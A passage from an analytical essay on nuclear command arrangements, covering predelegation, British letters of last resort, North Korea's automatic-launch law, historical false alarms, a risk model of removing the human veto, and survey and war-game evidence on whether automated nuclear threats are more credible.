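The United States relied more on officers. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorized some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, and later presidents kept this predelegation. According to Blair, commanders could order nuclear retaliation under conditions much like those for a Soviet reserve command post, notably if they had lost contact with the national leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He traced predelegation through at least the mid-1980s, presumed in 1993 that it was still in force, and urged the president to revoke it.

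In the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson insisted that only a president could decide to use nuclear weapons, although he had kept in force Eisenhower's secret instructions giving generals that authority. Soviet planners who believed him would have concluded that killing the president might prevent retaliation. By keeping the instructions secret, American presidents gave up the same deterrent benefit as Soviet leaders did, presumably because the truth would have alarmed voters and allies.

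Predelegation makes it more likely that somebody will be able to give the order to retaliate, but it does not commit anyone to giving it. A living president can withdraw the authority, and a commander who has it may decide not to use it. Predelegation also adds people who could give the order by mistake, which was part of Blair's objection.

The American airborne command post had the same purpose as Perimeter. For most of the Cold War the United States kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock, so that somebody could respond if the Soviet Union destroyed Washington. Thompson thought its effect was not very different from Perimeter's, but he said the Americans told the Soviets about it to deter them. The aircraft left the decision with a person, and it is probably the best American example of a system that a government used to make retaliation after a strike on its leadership more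 believable.

The closest American equivalent to the Soviet command rockets was the Emergency Rocket Communications System, in service from the 1960s until 1991. Transmitters on some Minuteman missiles would broadcast orders to the bombers, submarines and missile crews that had survived an attack. Someone still had to order the launch, and, unlike in the Soviet silos, the crews who heard the message had to check it and carry it out.

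Soviet officers knew about the American system and may have copied the idea. Danilevich told Hines that the Americans "had it earlier" and that the Soviets built the same type. He seems to have believed that the American version was just as automatic, until Hines explained that somebody had to push a button. Korobushin recalled that the Americans had flying command posts and that in 1977 his side developed a "similar but better" system. Soviet designers often built what the Americans had, so imitation is another possible motive for Perimeter, separate from making a threat believable.

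### The British letters

On taking office, each British prime minister handwrites the same letter to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear missile submarines. The commander keeps it in a safe and opens it only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government. According to public accounts, the prime minister can order retaliation, forbid it, leave it to the commander's judgment or place the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

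The public knows that these "letters of last resort" exist, but only the writer knows what they say. A prime minister can therefore threaten retaliation in public and forbid it in the letter. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said years later that he would have ordered retaliation if he had thought it necessary, but that he could never have forgiven himself if he had lived afterwards.

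This avoids Kavka's problem of rational leaders who cannot sincerely intend to retaliate. A prime minister doesn't need that intention as long as the enemy cannot rule it out. An attacker who stands to gain 10 or lose 990, as in the earlier example, would have to be more than 99% sure that nobody would retaliate. It is hard to see how a foreign government could be that sure about a sealed letter.

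Britain's letters of last resort bind the prime minister who wrote them, because a dead prime minister cannot change the orders. But those orders may be not to retaliate, and the submarine commander could still disobey them.

### North Korea's announcement

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear forces that promises automatic retaliation. Under the law, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces puts the nuclear command and control system "in danger". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* adds that the strike is to follow an "operation plan decided in advance", and that no earlier North Korean text had included such a provision.

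The clause was fairly clearly meant to deter an attack on North Korea's leadership. South Korean and American forces had practised decapitation strikes in joint exercises, and the Arms Control Association reads the clause as a signal that killing the leadership would not neutralise the country's nuclear weapons. Belyakov's notification followed the same logic, but North Korea announced its clause publicly and in peacetime. The law describes the nuclear forces in general as a means of preventing war, according to Nonproarchive's *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022).

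It is much less clear what would happen after an attack. "Automatically" might mean that sensors and computers would launch the missiles, or equally that officers have standing orders to launch without waiting for Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. A plan decided in advance could involve either, and the published wording does not specify which. If "automatically" refers to standing orders, North Korea has announced a strict form of predelegation.

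North Korea's new nuclear law gives Kim "monolithic command" over the nuclear forces, according to *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News. *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, compares the law with its 2013 predecessor. The new law creates a command organisation to assist with nuclear decisions, but APLN expects its role to be nominal because Kim still holds control. For the automatic launch clause to work, he would have to give up some of that control by giving officers or machines the means to launch while he was still alive, and a dictator has good reasons not to trust anyone with that. Announcing the arrangement requires him to give up very little by comparison, so the announcement is weak evidence that the arrangement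 exists.

The clause is also vague about what would trigger a launch. The command system has only to be "in danger", and the attack need not be nuclear. *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that another part of the law permits nuclear use when a lethal military attack on important strategic targets "has been carried out or is imminent". APLN warns that these provisions greatly increase the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation.

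Kim said the law made North Korea's nuclear status "irreversible", and in September 2023 the parliament wrote the country's nuclear policy into the constitution. He can still change or ignore the automatic clause, because he controls the parliament.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who decides last | Can anyone stop it after activation? | Announced? | What it was for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
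| Perimeter in Soviet times | Probably the crew of a reserve command post | The leaders, while alive and in contact; after that, the crew | No | Retaliation after decapitation, and perhaps time for leaders to wait |
| Belyakov's proposal (never adopted) | The leaders who switch it on | Only those leaders, if they survive | Yes, to the adversary during a crisis | Deterring a decapitating strike |
| US predelegation | The authorised commander | The president, while alive and in contact; after that, the commander | No | Retaliation after decapitation |
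| Emergency Rocket Communications System | The crews who receive the order | The crews, by refusing | Not as a threat, but Soviet officers knew of it | Getting an order through |
| British letters of last resort | The prime minister in advance, or the submarine commander | The prime minister, while alive; after that, only a commander who disobeys | The letters are public, their contents secret | Settling the decision before the government is lost |
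| North Korea's 2022 law | Unclear: Kim in advance, or his officers | Unclear | Yes | Deterring a decapitating strike |

No arrangement known to have operated meets all the conditions for a commitment device. Perimeter and predelegation fail because the enemy did not know about them. They also did little to stop anyone from holding back, since they only ensured that somebody could still retaliate, and that person could refuse. The American rockets only carried a message. Enemies do know about the British letters, but they cannot tell whether a letter commits anyone to retaliate. American ambiguity about launch on warning also fails because it left the president free to do nothing.

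On paper, Belyakov's proposal comes closest to a system built to make a threat believable. The adversary would have known about the system in time, and could have avoided setting it off by not attacking. The leaders could have reversed it, but not after a decapitating strike, the attack it was supposed to prevent. Moscow had no obvious way to prove to the Americans that the system was on without also showing them how to defeat it.

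North Korea's law has the right form for a threat because it announces a response that depends on what the enemy does. But outsiders can't tell whether anything backs up the announcement, or exactly what they would have to avoid. An American commander planning a conventional strike on a North Korean headquarters could not learn from the text whether the strike would trigger a nuclear launch.

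## How did false alarms end, and what would removing the human veto have cost?

Warning systems produce many mistaken signals, and a system that retaliates without a human decision would act on some of them. American officers at four command posts handled unclear signals through three levels of conference call. Duty officers held the lowest level, the missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

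*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee, counts 3,703 routine conferences held by duty officers from January 1979 through June 1980. They held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

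The Soviet record is much thinner. Podvig had to assemble it from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews, because almost no documents are available. The table lists the best-documented cases from both countries.

| Case | Cause | How far it went | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union, mid-1970s | A malfunction sent missile command centers an order to go on alert | One division obeyed | The other centers recognised a mistake |
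| Soviet Union, January 13, 1978 | A radar commander ran training data that showed an attack from China | The General Staff's command post | The early-warning army's command center called it off |
| United States, October 3, 1979 | A radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile | Threat assessment conference | No second radar confirmed it |
| United States, November 9, 1979 | A simulated attack got into the live warning displays | Threat assessment conference; the president's command aircraft took off | Other sensors showed no attack |
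| United States, June 3 and 6, 1980 | A faulty chip corrupted the missile counts | Threat assessment conference on June 3; bomber crews started their engines both times | The sensors showed no launches |
| Soviet Union, September 26, 1983 | Satellite software misread sunlight | Apparently the General Staff's command post | The duty officer reported a false alarm, and nobody above him acted |
| Russia, January 25, 1995 | A radar detected a Norwegian research rocket | A command center in Moscow; the president's part is disputed | Unclear, but no account has the leaders giving a preliminary command |

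### The training data and the faulty chip

The most convincing American false alarm came in November 1979. Screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that runs the warning system, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Pentagon officials told reporters that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the regular display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

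Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Six minutes into the alarm, satellite data had still not confirmed an attack.

Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that this false warning had the pattern of an all-out strike on command posts, bombers and missiles. Earlier ones had tended to look odd. The warning appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon at the same time. An officer who checked whether the attack made military sense, or whether other command posts could see it, would have found nothing wrong. Only sensors that did not depend on NORAD's computer could expose the error.

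A faulty chip worth less than fifty cents caused the June 1980 false alarms. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message to check the lines. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

Podvig's research site, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023), used declassified documents to reconstruct what followed. At 2:25 a.m. on June 3, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, but then showed 2,020 ICBMs. Twelve minutes after the first reading, a display at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine missiles. The alert lasted 33 minutes, although the satellites and radars reported no launches.

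Air Force staff told the Senate investigators that they had recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war.

The Russian Nuclear Forces Project finds people's behavior less reassuring. It is hard to see why the Pentagon's duty officer moved up to a threat assessment conference ten minutes after convening the first call if everybody knew the data were false. According to the senators, this was a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. On June 6, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and the false numbers came back. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their planes again and kept its alert going for 13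 minutes after the conference ended.

Both readings are partly right. Starting a bomber's engines is reversible, and nobody came close to ordering a launch. But officers kept following their checklists after they had good reason to stop, so having a person present is weaker protection than the outcome suggests. Harold Brown told Carter that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, and that "human safeguards" would keep it from going too far. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thought this too optimistic. If the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

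The repairs after June 1980 were simple. Engineers gave NORAD a display of what it was sending to the other posts, which it had been unable to see before, and removed missile counts from the test message. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before alerting the crews. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the defense secretary, the command centers would also keep a secure telephone link open until a review of the whole system was complete, so that officers could overrule a false computer warning by voice.

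A computer could also compare two feeds, so a well-designed automatic system might have caught the faulty chip's error. This is probably the best argument against treating June 1980 as proof that only people can catch such errors. But designers have to think of the check beforehand, and before June 1980 nobody at NORAD had thought to guard against a test message turning into an attack report.

### The call to Brzezinski

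Robert Gates's story of the night calls to Brzezinski doesn't fit any single false alarm. In his account, Odom called at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He was one minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed exercise tapes for the false alarm.

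In 2001 Burr dated the call to 1980 but attributed it to the exercise tape. The Archive's 2012 account gives the date as November 9, 1979, as do most later accounts. The tape points to November, since only that alarm involved exercise data. The figure of 2,200 looks more like the chip's output, which was mostly numbers made of 2s and zeros, but 250 does not fit that pattern. The June 3 alarm certainly happened at night, and Odom wrote afterwards that he had monitored the conference call and found it "eerie".

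Two other documents bear on the date, though neither settles it. After the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message, which Vance (1979) passed on. Brezhnev complained of reports that no responsible official, including the president and the defense secretary, had heard about the alarm at the time. The Archive thinks officials had misled the press about this. The other document is a memo Odom wrote to Brzezinski on October 3, 1979, about that day's 4 a.m. call. Brzezinski evidently had not been on the call.

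Gates was retelling Brzezinski's memory, and either man may have merged two alarms, so the November date is uncertain. Whichever night it was, Brzezinski had already decided to retaliate if the attack was confirmed. He stopped because of the report from the other sensors, not because he had doubts about retaliating.

### Did Petrov prevent a war?

In the standard account, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov saved the world by telling his superiors that a missile warning was false. He was on duty at the satellite command center outside Moscow in September 1983, three weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner. The computer showed one American missile, then four more. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the satellites, which had formally entered service only nine months before. Blair called the incident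 the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war.

Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. The alarm had apparently gone automatically through the whole chain to the General Staff, so Petrov could not have suppressed it. His report followed the same route and helped, but the officers above him would probably have recognised the error without it, because alarms reached them fairly regularly and they knew the system was unreliable. Podvig has found no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on this one. Even if it had, it could at most have brought about a preliminary command at that stage, and the leaders would still have waited for explosions.

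The last step depends on Podvig's wider view that Soviet leaders did not plan to launch on warning. Korobushin said he had built the forces to do exactly that, and if he was right, the conclusion is less comforting. The other points hold either way, and nobody has produced evidence that a launch was near. Petrov's judgment was sound, and it was one of several checks.

The false alarm would have mattered much more in a system that launched on satellite warnings alone. After the alarm, Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction, so an automatic self-test would presumably have found none either. Petrov doubted the alarm because there was no visual confirmation and because it didn't fit his idea of how a war would begin.

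The Norwegian rocket of 1995 is weaker evidence of a near-disaster than its fame suggests. The rocket, a Black Brant XII on a scientific flight, was much larger than any previously launched from that site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometers. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear suitcase to talk to his commanders. According to Podvig, no disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed this, and some evidence suggests that officials only demonstrated the suitcase to him the day after the launch. If Yeltsin's account was untrue, the alarm may have gone no further than a command center.

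Two older Soviet incidents involved no enemy activity. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East wanted to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and it sent a warning of a Chinese attack all the way to the General Staff. The early-warning army's command center cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In March 1979 operators processed a calibration track of an American missile as if it were real.

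The mistaken order that Yarynich described dates from the mid-1970s. Some accounts call it a preliminary command, but Yarynich used that phrase differently. The order was to raise the alert level, and it would not have opened the channels for a launch order. About thirty command centers received it, and all but one ignored it. The judgment that led them to do so would be harder to program than a comparison between two radars.

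### What would automation have added?

Let a be the number of false alarms a year that meet the launch criteria, and v the share of them that people stop. With people deciding, the yearly risk of accidental war is about a(1 − v). Without people deciding, it is about a, so automation adds av.

If a = 0.02, or one such alarm every fifty years, and v = 0.95, the risk with a human veto is 0.1% a year, or about 4% over 40 years. Without the veto, it is 2% a year, or about 55% over 40 years.

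These numbers are invented. The calculation assumes that alarms arrive independently and at a steady rate, that people are equally likely to stop each one, and that every mistaken launch leads to war. It also assumes that the machine has no checks of its own to replace some of the human ones. If engineers added such checks, fewer alarms would meet the criteria and *a* would fall.

The record isn't enough to determine either number. If the criterion were only that a display showed a large attack, four U.S. alarms would have met it in seven months, on November 9, 1979, and on May 28, June 3 and June 6, 1980, so a would be far above 0.02. (On May 28, displays showed thousands of missiles for about six seconds.) If the criterion required satellites and radars to indicate the same attack independently, apparently none of the alarms in the table would have met it.

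The value of v is even less certain. People have stopped every known false alarm, but most of those alarms came with obvious contradictions. Even if people had stopped ten difficult alarms out of ten, a true success rate of only 75% would produce that record about 6% of the time. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because historians probably could not be studying these alarms if one of them had ended in nuclear war.

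Automation might still be justified if it made a deliberate attack less likely. Let d be the yearly fall in that risk. If an accidental war and a deliberate one are equally bad, automation reduces the total risk only when d is greater than av. In the example, av is 1.9 percentage points, so a country that faced a 1% yearly risk of deliberate attack could not reduce its total risk through automation, even if automation removed the risk of deliberate attack completely.

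Such a large benefit is harder to believe because even a small chance of retaliation may deter an attacker. The benefit would be greatest for a country whose enemy expected a decapitating strike to succeed, but that country could choose a less error-prone trigger than sensor warnings.

### Which signal sets it off?

None of the events in the table involved a nuclear explosion, so they should not have triggered a system that required both explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, as long as it detected explosions directly.

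That condition matters because false warning data can include false impacts. The radar error of October 1979 generated a report of a launch and an impact. On June 3, 1980, a display showed 220 ICBMs, all as having already landed. A trigger that took its evidence of explosions from a shared computer could have accepted either report. To avoid this, it would need its own seismic, light or radiation sensors, and a way to keep test data out of them.

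Requiring two conditions helps most when they fail independently. Suppose the explosion sensors give a false signal once in ten years, and contact with the leaders is down for a thousandth of the time. If the failures were independent, they would coincide about once in 10,000 years. But a single event, such as a nuclear accident near the capital, could cause both. If one false explosion signal in a hundred came with a loss of contact, they would coincide about once in 1,000 years. The table compares these invented cases, with people again stopping 95% of the errors where they have the final decision.

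| Trigger | False triggers a year | Yearly risk with people | Yearly risk without people | Risk over 40 years without people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor warning | 0.02 | 0.1% | 2% | 55% |
| Explosions and lost contact, with a common cause | 0.001 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Explosions and lost contact, by chance only | 0.0001 | 0.0005% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

On these numbers, an automatic system that waits for explosions is about as safe as one in which people decide whether to launch on sensor warnings, even with some common causes. The trigger can therefore matter as much as the human veto. Removing people still multiplies the risk by twenty in every row, because every row uses the same v. In practice v would probably be lower in the last two rows, because an operator in a cut-off bunker has less to check an alarm against than a NORAD officer does.

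Waiting is also dangerous, because the first warheads land before any response. Odom thought the government should be willing to accept that danger. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a memo he wrote to Brzezinski after the June 1980 alarms, he wanted forces and a command system that could ride out a very large attack and respond "at a time of our choosing", instead of in the five or ten minutes that NORAD could provide.

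### Switching it on only in a crisis

A government could also reduce the risk by switching on an automatic system only in a crisis. Suppose a system triggered by sensor warnings would produce 0.02 false triggers a year if it were always on. Having it on for only two weeks every ten years would cut the average risk from 2% a year to about 0.008%. Deterrence would fall by a smaller proportion, because a deliberate attack is most likely in a crisis, when the system would be on.

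But errors may be more frequent in a crisis, when forces move, commanders test equipment, and the other side may fire missiles in exercises. False warnings occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, some of them involving NORAD. If a crisis makes false triggers ten times as frequent, the average risk is about 0.08% a year, and each two-week crisis period carries a 0.8% chance of accidental war. For a system that waits for explosions, the main danger would be a conventional war that cut the leaders' communications, because one of its two conditions would already be met.

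Officers would also find it harder to dismiss a false alarm during a crisis. Podvig writes that they could reject alarms in ordinary times partly because they believed nuclear war would follow a long crisis. Even in the tense autumn of 1983, Petrov could reason that an attack out of nowhere was unlikely. An officer who saw the same signal after a week of fighting in Europe could not have reasoned that way.

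This makes the human veto less useful in a crisis, though it still helps. If v fell from 0.95 to 0.5, people would still halve the 0.8% chance, to 0.4%. The gap between the automatic and human systems would narrow, but only because the human one had become more dangerous. A government worried about this could require evidence of explosions before any launch, which would help whether a person or a circuit gave the final order.

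## Are automated threats more believable?

Automating retaliation adds a risk of accidental war, so a government that did it for deterrence would need its threats to become much more credible in return. No government is known to have backed a demand in a crisis with a working automatic launch system, so historians have no case to study. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tried to measure the gain in credibility in *Out of the Loop*, using survey experiments on British citizens and Members of Parliament.

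### A Russian threat over Estonia

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to help defend.

Respondents first read an ambiguous threat in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, but did not mention nuclear weapons. After answering some questions, they read a version with an explicit threat that Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO crossed this red line.

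Members of the public read one of two versions of this threat, chosen at random. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would have the final say, and Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated group also read that the launch system was on.

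Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also rated their support for crossing it, which measured how well the threat worked.

Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 citizens in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024. For the February survey, they removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. In October 2024, 117 MPs read all three threats in this milder wording, with the two explicit ones in random order, and answered fewer questions than the citizens had.

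### Making the threat explicit

Explicit threats worked better than the ambiguous one. In the 2023 survey, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing the red line fell from 54% to 45%.

The explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Respondents saw the country as more dangerous, were more willing to raise British defense spending significantly, and were less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons.

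MPs' estimates changed much less. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the ambiguous threat. Their estimate was 3.6 percentage points higher when Putin kept the decision and 4.5 points higher when the computer made it.

These comparisons are weakened by the fact that everyone read the ambiguous threat first. People who answer the same questions again after reading a plainly harsher version may guess what the researchers expect. Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that such guessing rarely changes results much, and people who wish to seem consistent would change their answers less. But the comparisons also provide little evidence about the effect of automation, because a threat that left Putin in charge had a similar effect.

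### What the computer added

The harder test compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that Putin would carry out himself. The table shows the difference automation made.

| Measure | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
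| Willingness to back down | 20% strongly opposed crossing the red line, against 10.9% | Higher, but not significant | About 9 points fewer supported crossing it |
| Estimated chance of a nuclear accident | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

The credibility result from 2023 is strong. If automation had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand surveys, and the result held under the milder wording used in 2024. But the public was clearly more willing to back down only in the 2023 survey.

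In the 2023 survey, the two explicit threats did not differ significantly in their effect on how dangerous people thought Russia was, or on their views on military spending and disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any explicit nuclear threat had pushed these opinions close to their limits.

The MPs were more willing to back down when the threat came from a computer than when it came from Putin, although they thought the computer hardly more likely to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive a retreat more easily if a computer had made the threat.

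The effect on MPs could also be small. Nine percentage points is about ten of the 117 MPs, and the reported p-value of about 0.02 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 17 points. On the full seven-point scale, automation shifted the average by only 0.18. The preprint reports a p-value of about 0.04 for that shift, apparently from a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that automation weakens a threat, would give about 0.08.

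It is unclear whether the MPs responded more to the automation or to the explicit mention of nuclear weapons, because the two measures give different results. Between the ambiguous threat and the automated one, the MPs' average willingness to back down rose by 0.56 on the seven-point scale, and making the threat explicit accounted for 0.39 of that. The share of MPs who supported crossing the line fell by 13.3 percentage points, and automation accounted for about nine of those points.

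Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence for automation "somewhat inconsistent" in both the preprint and the journal version, *Delegating Destruction* (2026). The main results did not change, but the journal version has the ambiguous threat in an appendix. This makes automation seem to have fewer drawbacks for the state that uses it, because support for military spending rose and support for disarmament fell only in comparison with the ambiguous threat. Schwartz and Horowitz had noted in the preprint that leaders often hesitate to threaten nuclear use explicitly, so an ambiguous threat may be the more realistic alternative.

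In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, published on the website War on the Rocks in August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz called the effects "meaningful but modest". They put the increase in the public's belief at over 13 points, compared with 12.3 in the journal. The article mentions more than 1,000 citizens, so the higher figure may come from the 2024 survey.

### From a questionnaire to a crisis

The biggest difference between the survey and a real crisis is that respondents were told two intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automatic system existed. A government facing such a threat would have to work this out for itself, and a commitment device works only if the other side believes it exists.

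Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that this would be extremely difficult. A state is very unlikely to share its source code with an enemy. Leaders also dislike giving up personal control, so others may doubt that they have done it. And if automated threats work, a state has a reason to pretend that it has automated its forces, since bluffing would bring the benefit without the danger.

If NATO leaders thought there was a one-in-four chance that Putin's system was real, and belief in nuclear use rose in proportion, the 12-point gain would shrink to about three points. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a modest probability might be enough to make a government consider backing down. That is plausible, but they did not vary how certain respondents were about the system. They think a claim to have such a system would be more believable from a leader who was losing on the battlefield, or from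 an autocrat known to distrust his own army. Public statements might also help, because a leader caught bluffing would find it harder to make the same threat again.

A more believable threat also changes a person's decision only if it raises the perceived risk above the level that person will accept. Someone who would defend Estonia at any risk of nuclear use below 60% would still do so if their estimate rose from 40% to 52%. In the 2023 survey, between 42% and 47% of respondents still supported crossing the red line after an explicit threat. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this partly to Britain's obligation to Estonia and partly to a belief that Russia was bluffing.

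Few of the people surveyed would take part in the real decision. British MPs can pressure a prime minister, and the public can pressure both, but neither group would see the intelligence or negotiate with allies. Schwartz and Horowitz cite earlier studies in which public opinion affected what leaders were willing to do. Their surveys are therefore useful evidence of the political pressure a prime minister might face, but much weaker evidence of what he or she would do.

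The scenario also differs from the problem Perimeter was meant to solve. In it, Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons first, to protect a conquest, against states that could retaliate. A human leader would have strong reasons not to carry out that threat, so automating it could make it much more believable. Perimeter addressed doubt about whether anyone would be left to order retaliation, which the survey did not cover. The survey is therefore poor evidence that the Soviet Union would have deterred an attack better by announcing an automatic system.

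### How often have nuclear threats worked?

There is historical evidence about nuclear coercion in general, but none about automated threats. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, examines 210 "compellent" threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each one, a state demanded that another change its behavior or give something up, and threatened force if it refused. A threat counted as successful if the target complied without large-scale military action.

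*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017), a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, reports that states with nuclear weapons succeeded at coercion 20% of the time and states without them 32%. The nuclear states had only ten successes, and three of these were the same event, Serbia's withdrawal of heavy artillery from Sarajevo, counted once each for the United States, France and Britain. The book also looks closely at nine failures and at ten cases that many people regard as successes for nuclear coercion, including the Cuban missile crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that none of these ten cases was an unequivocal success.

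They argue that nuclear weapons are good for punishing an enemy but useless for seizing a town or freeing hostages, and that the political damage from using them would usually outweigh anything the coercer wanted. A state could in principle make its threat more believable by creating a risk it did not fully control, as Schelling proposed. But they think leaders "prefer to maintain control rather than cede it" and so rarely try this. This is also a reason to doubt that many leaders would install an automatic system for coercion.

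Other scholars dispute the finding. Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* reanalyzed the same threats and concluded that the nuclear balance between the two sides is fundamental to which threats succeed. It counts 16 successes in 69 attempts by non-nuclear states since 1945, or 23%, which is close to the nuclear states' 20%. Most of the gap between 20% and 32% therefore probably comes from threats made before nuclear weapons existed. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found a success rate of 30% for nuclear compellence and argued that a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage should help.

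In all these estimates, nuclear threats fail most of the time. But states choose when to make threats, and those with nuclear weapons may make more difficult demands, so the success rates can't show how often the same demands would have succeeded without the weapons.

Putin's threat over Estonia could be classed as either deterrence or compellence. He is trying to stop NATO from doing something it has not yet done, which is deterrence, and deterrence generally succeeds more often than compellence. But he is also trying to make NATO abandon an existing promise, which looks more like compellence. Sechser and Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states seize land and then hold it by deterring a response, though, according to Perkovich, they accept that Russia's actions in Ukraine may be a troubling exception. Schwartz and Horowitz compare their scenario to the Kargil War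 of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but failed to gain any territory.

### An angry leader may be frightening enough

*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) argues that a nuclear threat can leave something to chance even when leaders keep the final choice, because nobody can be sure how a frightened or humiliated person will choose. The paper therefore rejects the assumption behind the case for automation, that people will doubt a threat as long as a rational leader has to carry it out.

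They identify three sources of this risk. A leader may overreact to an accident, lose self-control after a provocation, or misread an action by someone outside the other leader's control. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 without Moscow's permission. This new danger arose by chance, but President Kennedy still had to decide how to respond, and Soviet leaders could not know what he would do.

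Pauly and McDermott hold that nuclear threats depend on a human choice, with one exception, a "preexisting doomsday machine". They say in a footnote that the Russians came closest to building one. Schwartz and Horowitz start from this exception and reason that a machine should be more convincing because it would act regardless of the consequences.

The MPs' estimates fit Pauly and McDermott's argument better. The MPs put the chance that Putin would choose to launch at 38.5%, almost the same as the 39.1% they gave for the computer, so they evidently did not think that a human decision made the threat empty. The two surveys of citizens did find a difference, which supports Schwartz and Horowitz on this point.

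### What players did with autonomous weapons

War games can show how people use and interpret automation against an opponent, although each game is a single story shaped by its players. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a game about a conventional conflict in East Asia. The Americans worked with Japan and South Korea to hold a dominant China in check, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons.

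To signal resolve, some players changed how much autonomy their weapons had. In Fukuda's account, Japan and the United States held a large naval exercise near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defenses set to full autonomy. China just watched, so the signal had no visible effect. This is only weak evidence against automated threats, because a missile defense that fires by itself threatens an attacker much less than a nuclear force that does.

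China's use of automation confused its opponents. Its AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the American players saw no point in the move. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down unmanned anti-submarine aircraft. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, and China responded with a full missile attack on their fleets.

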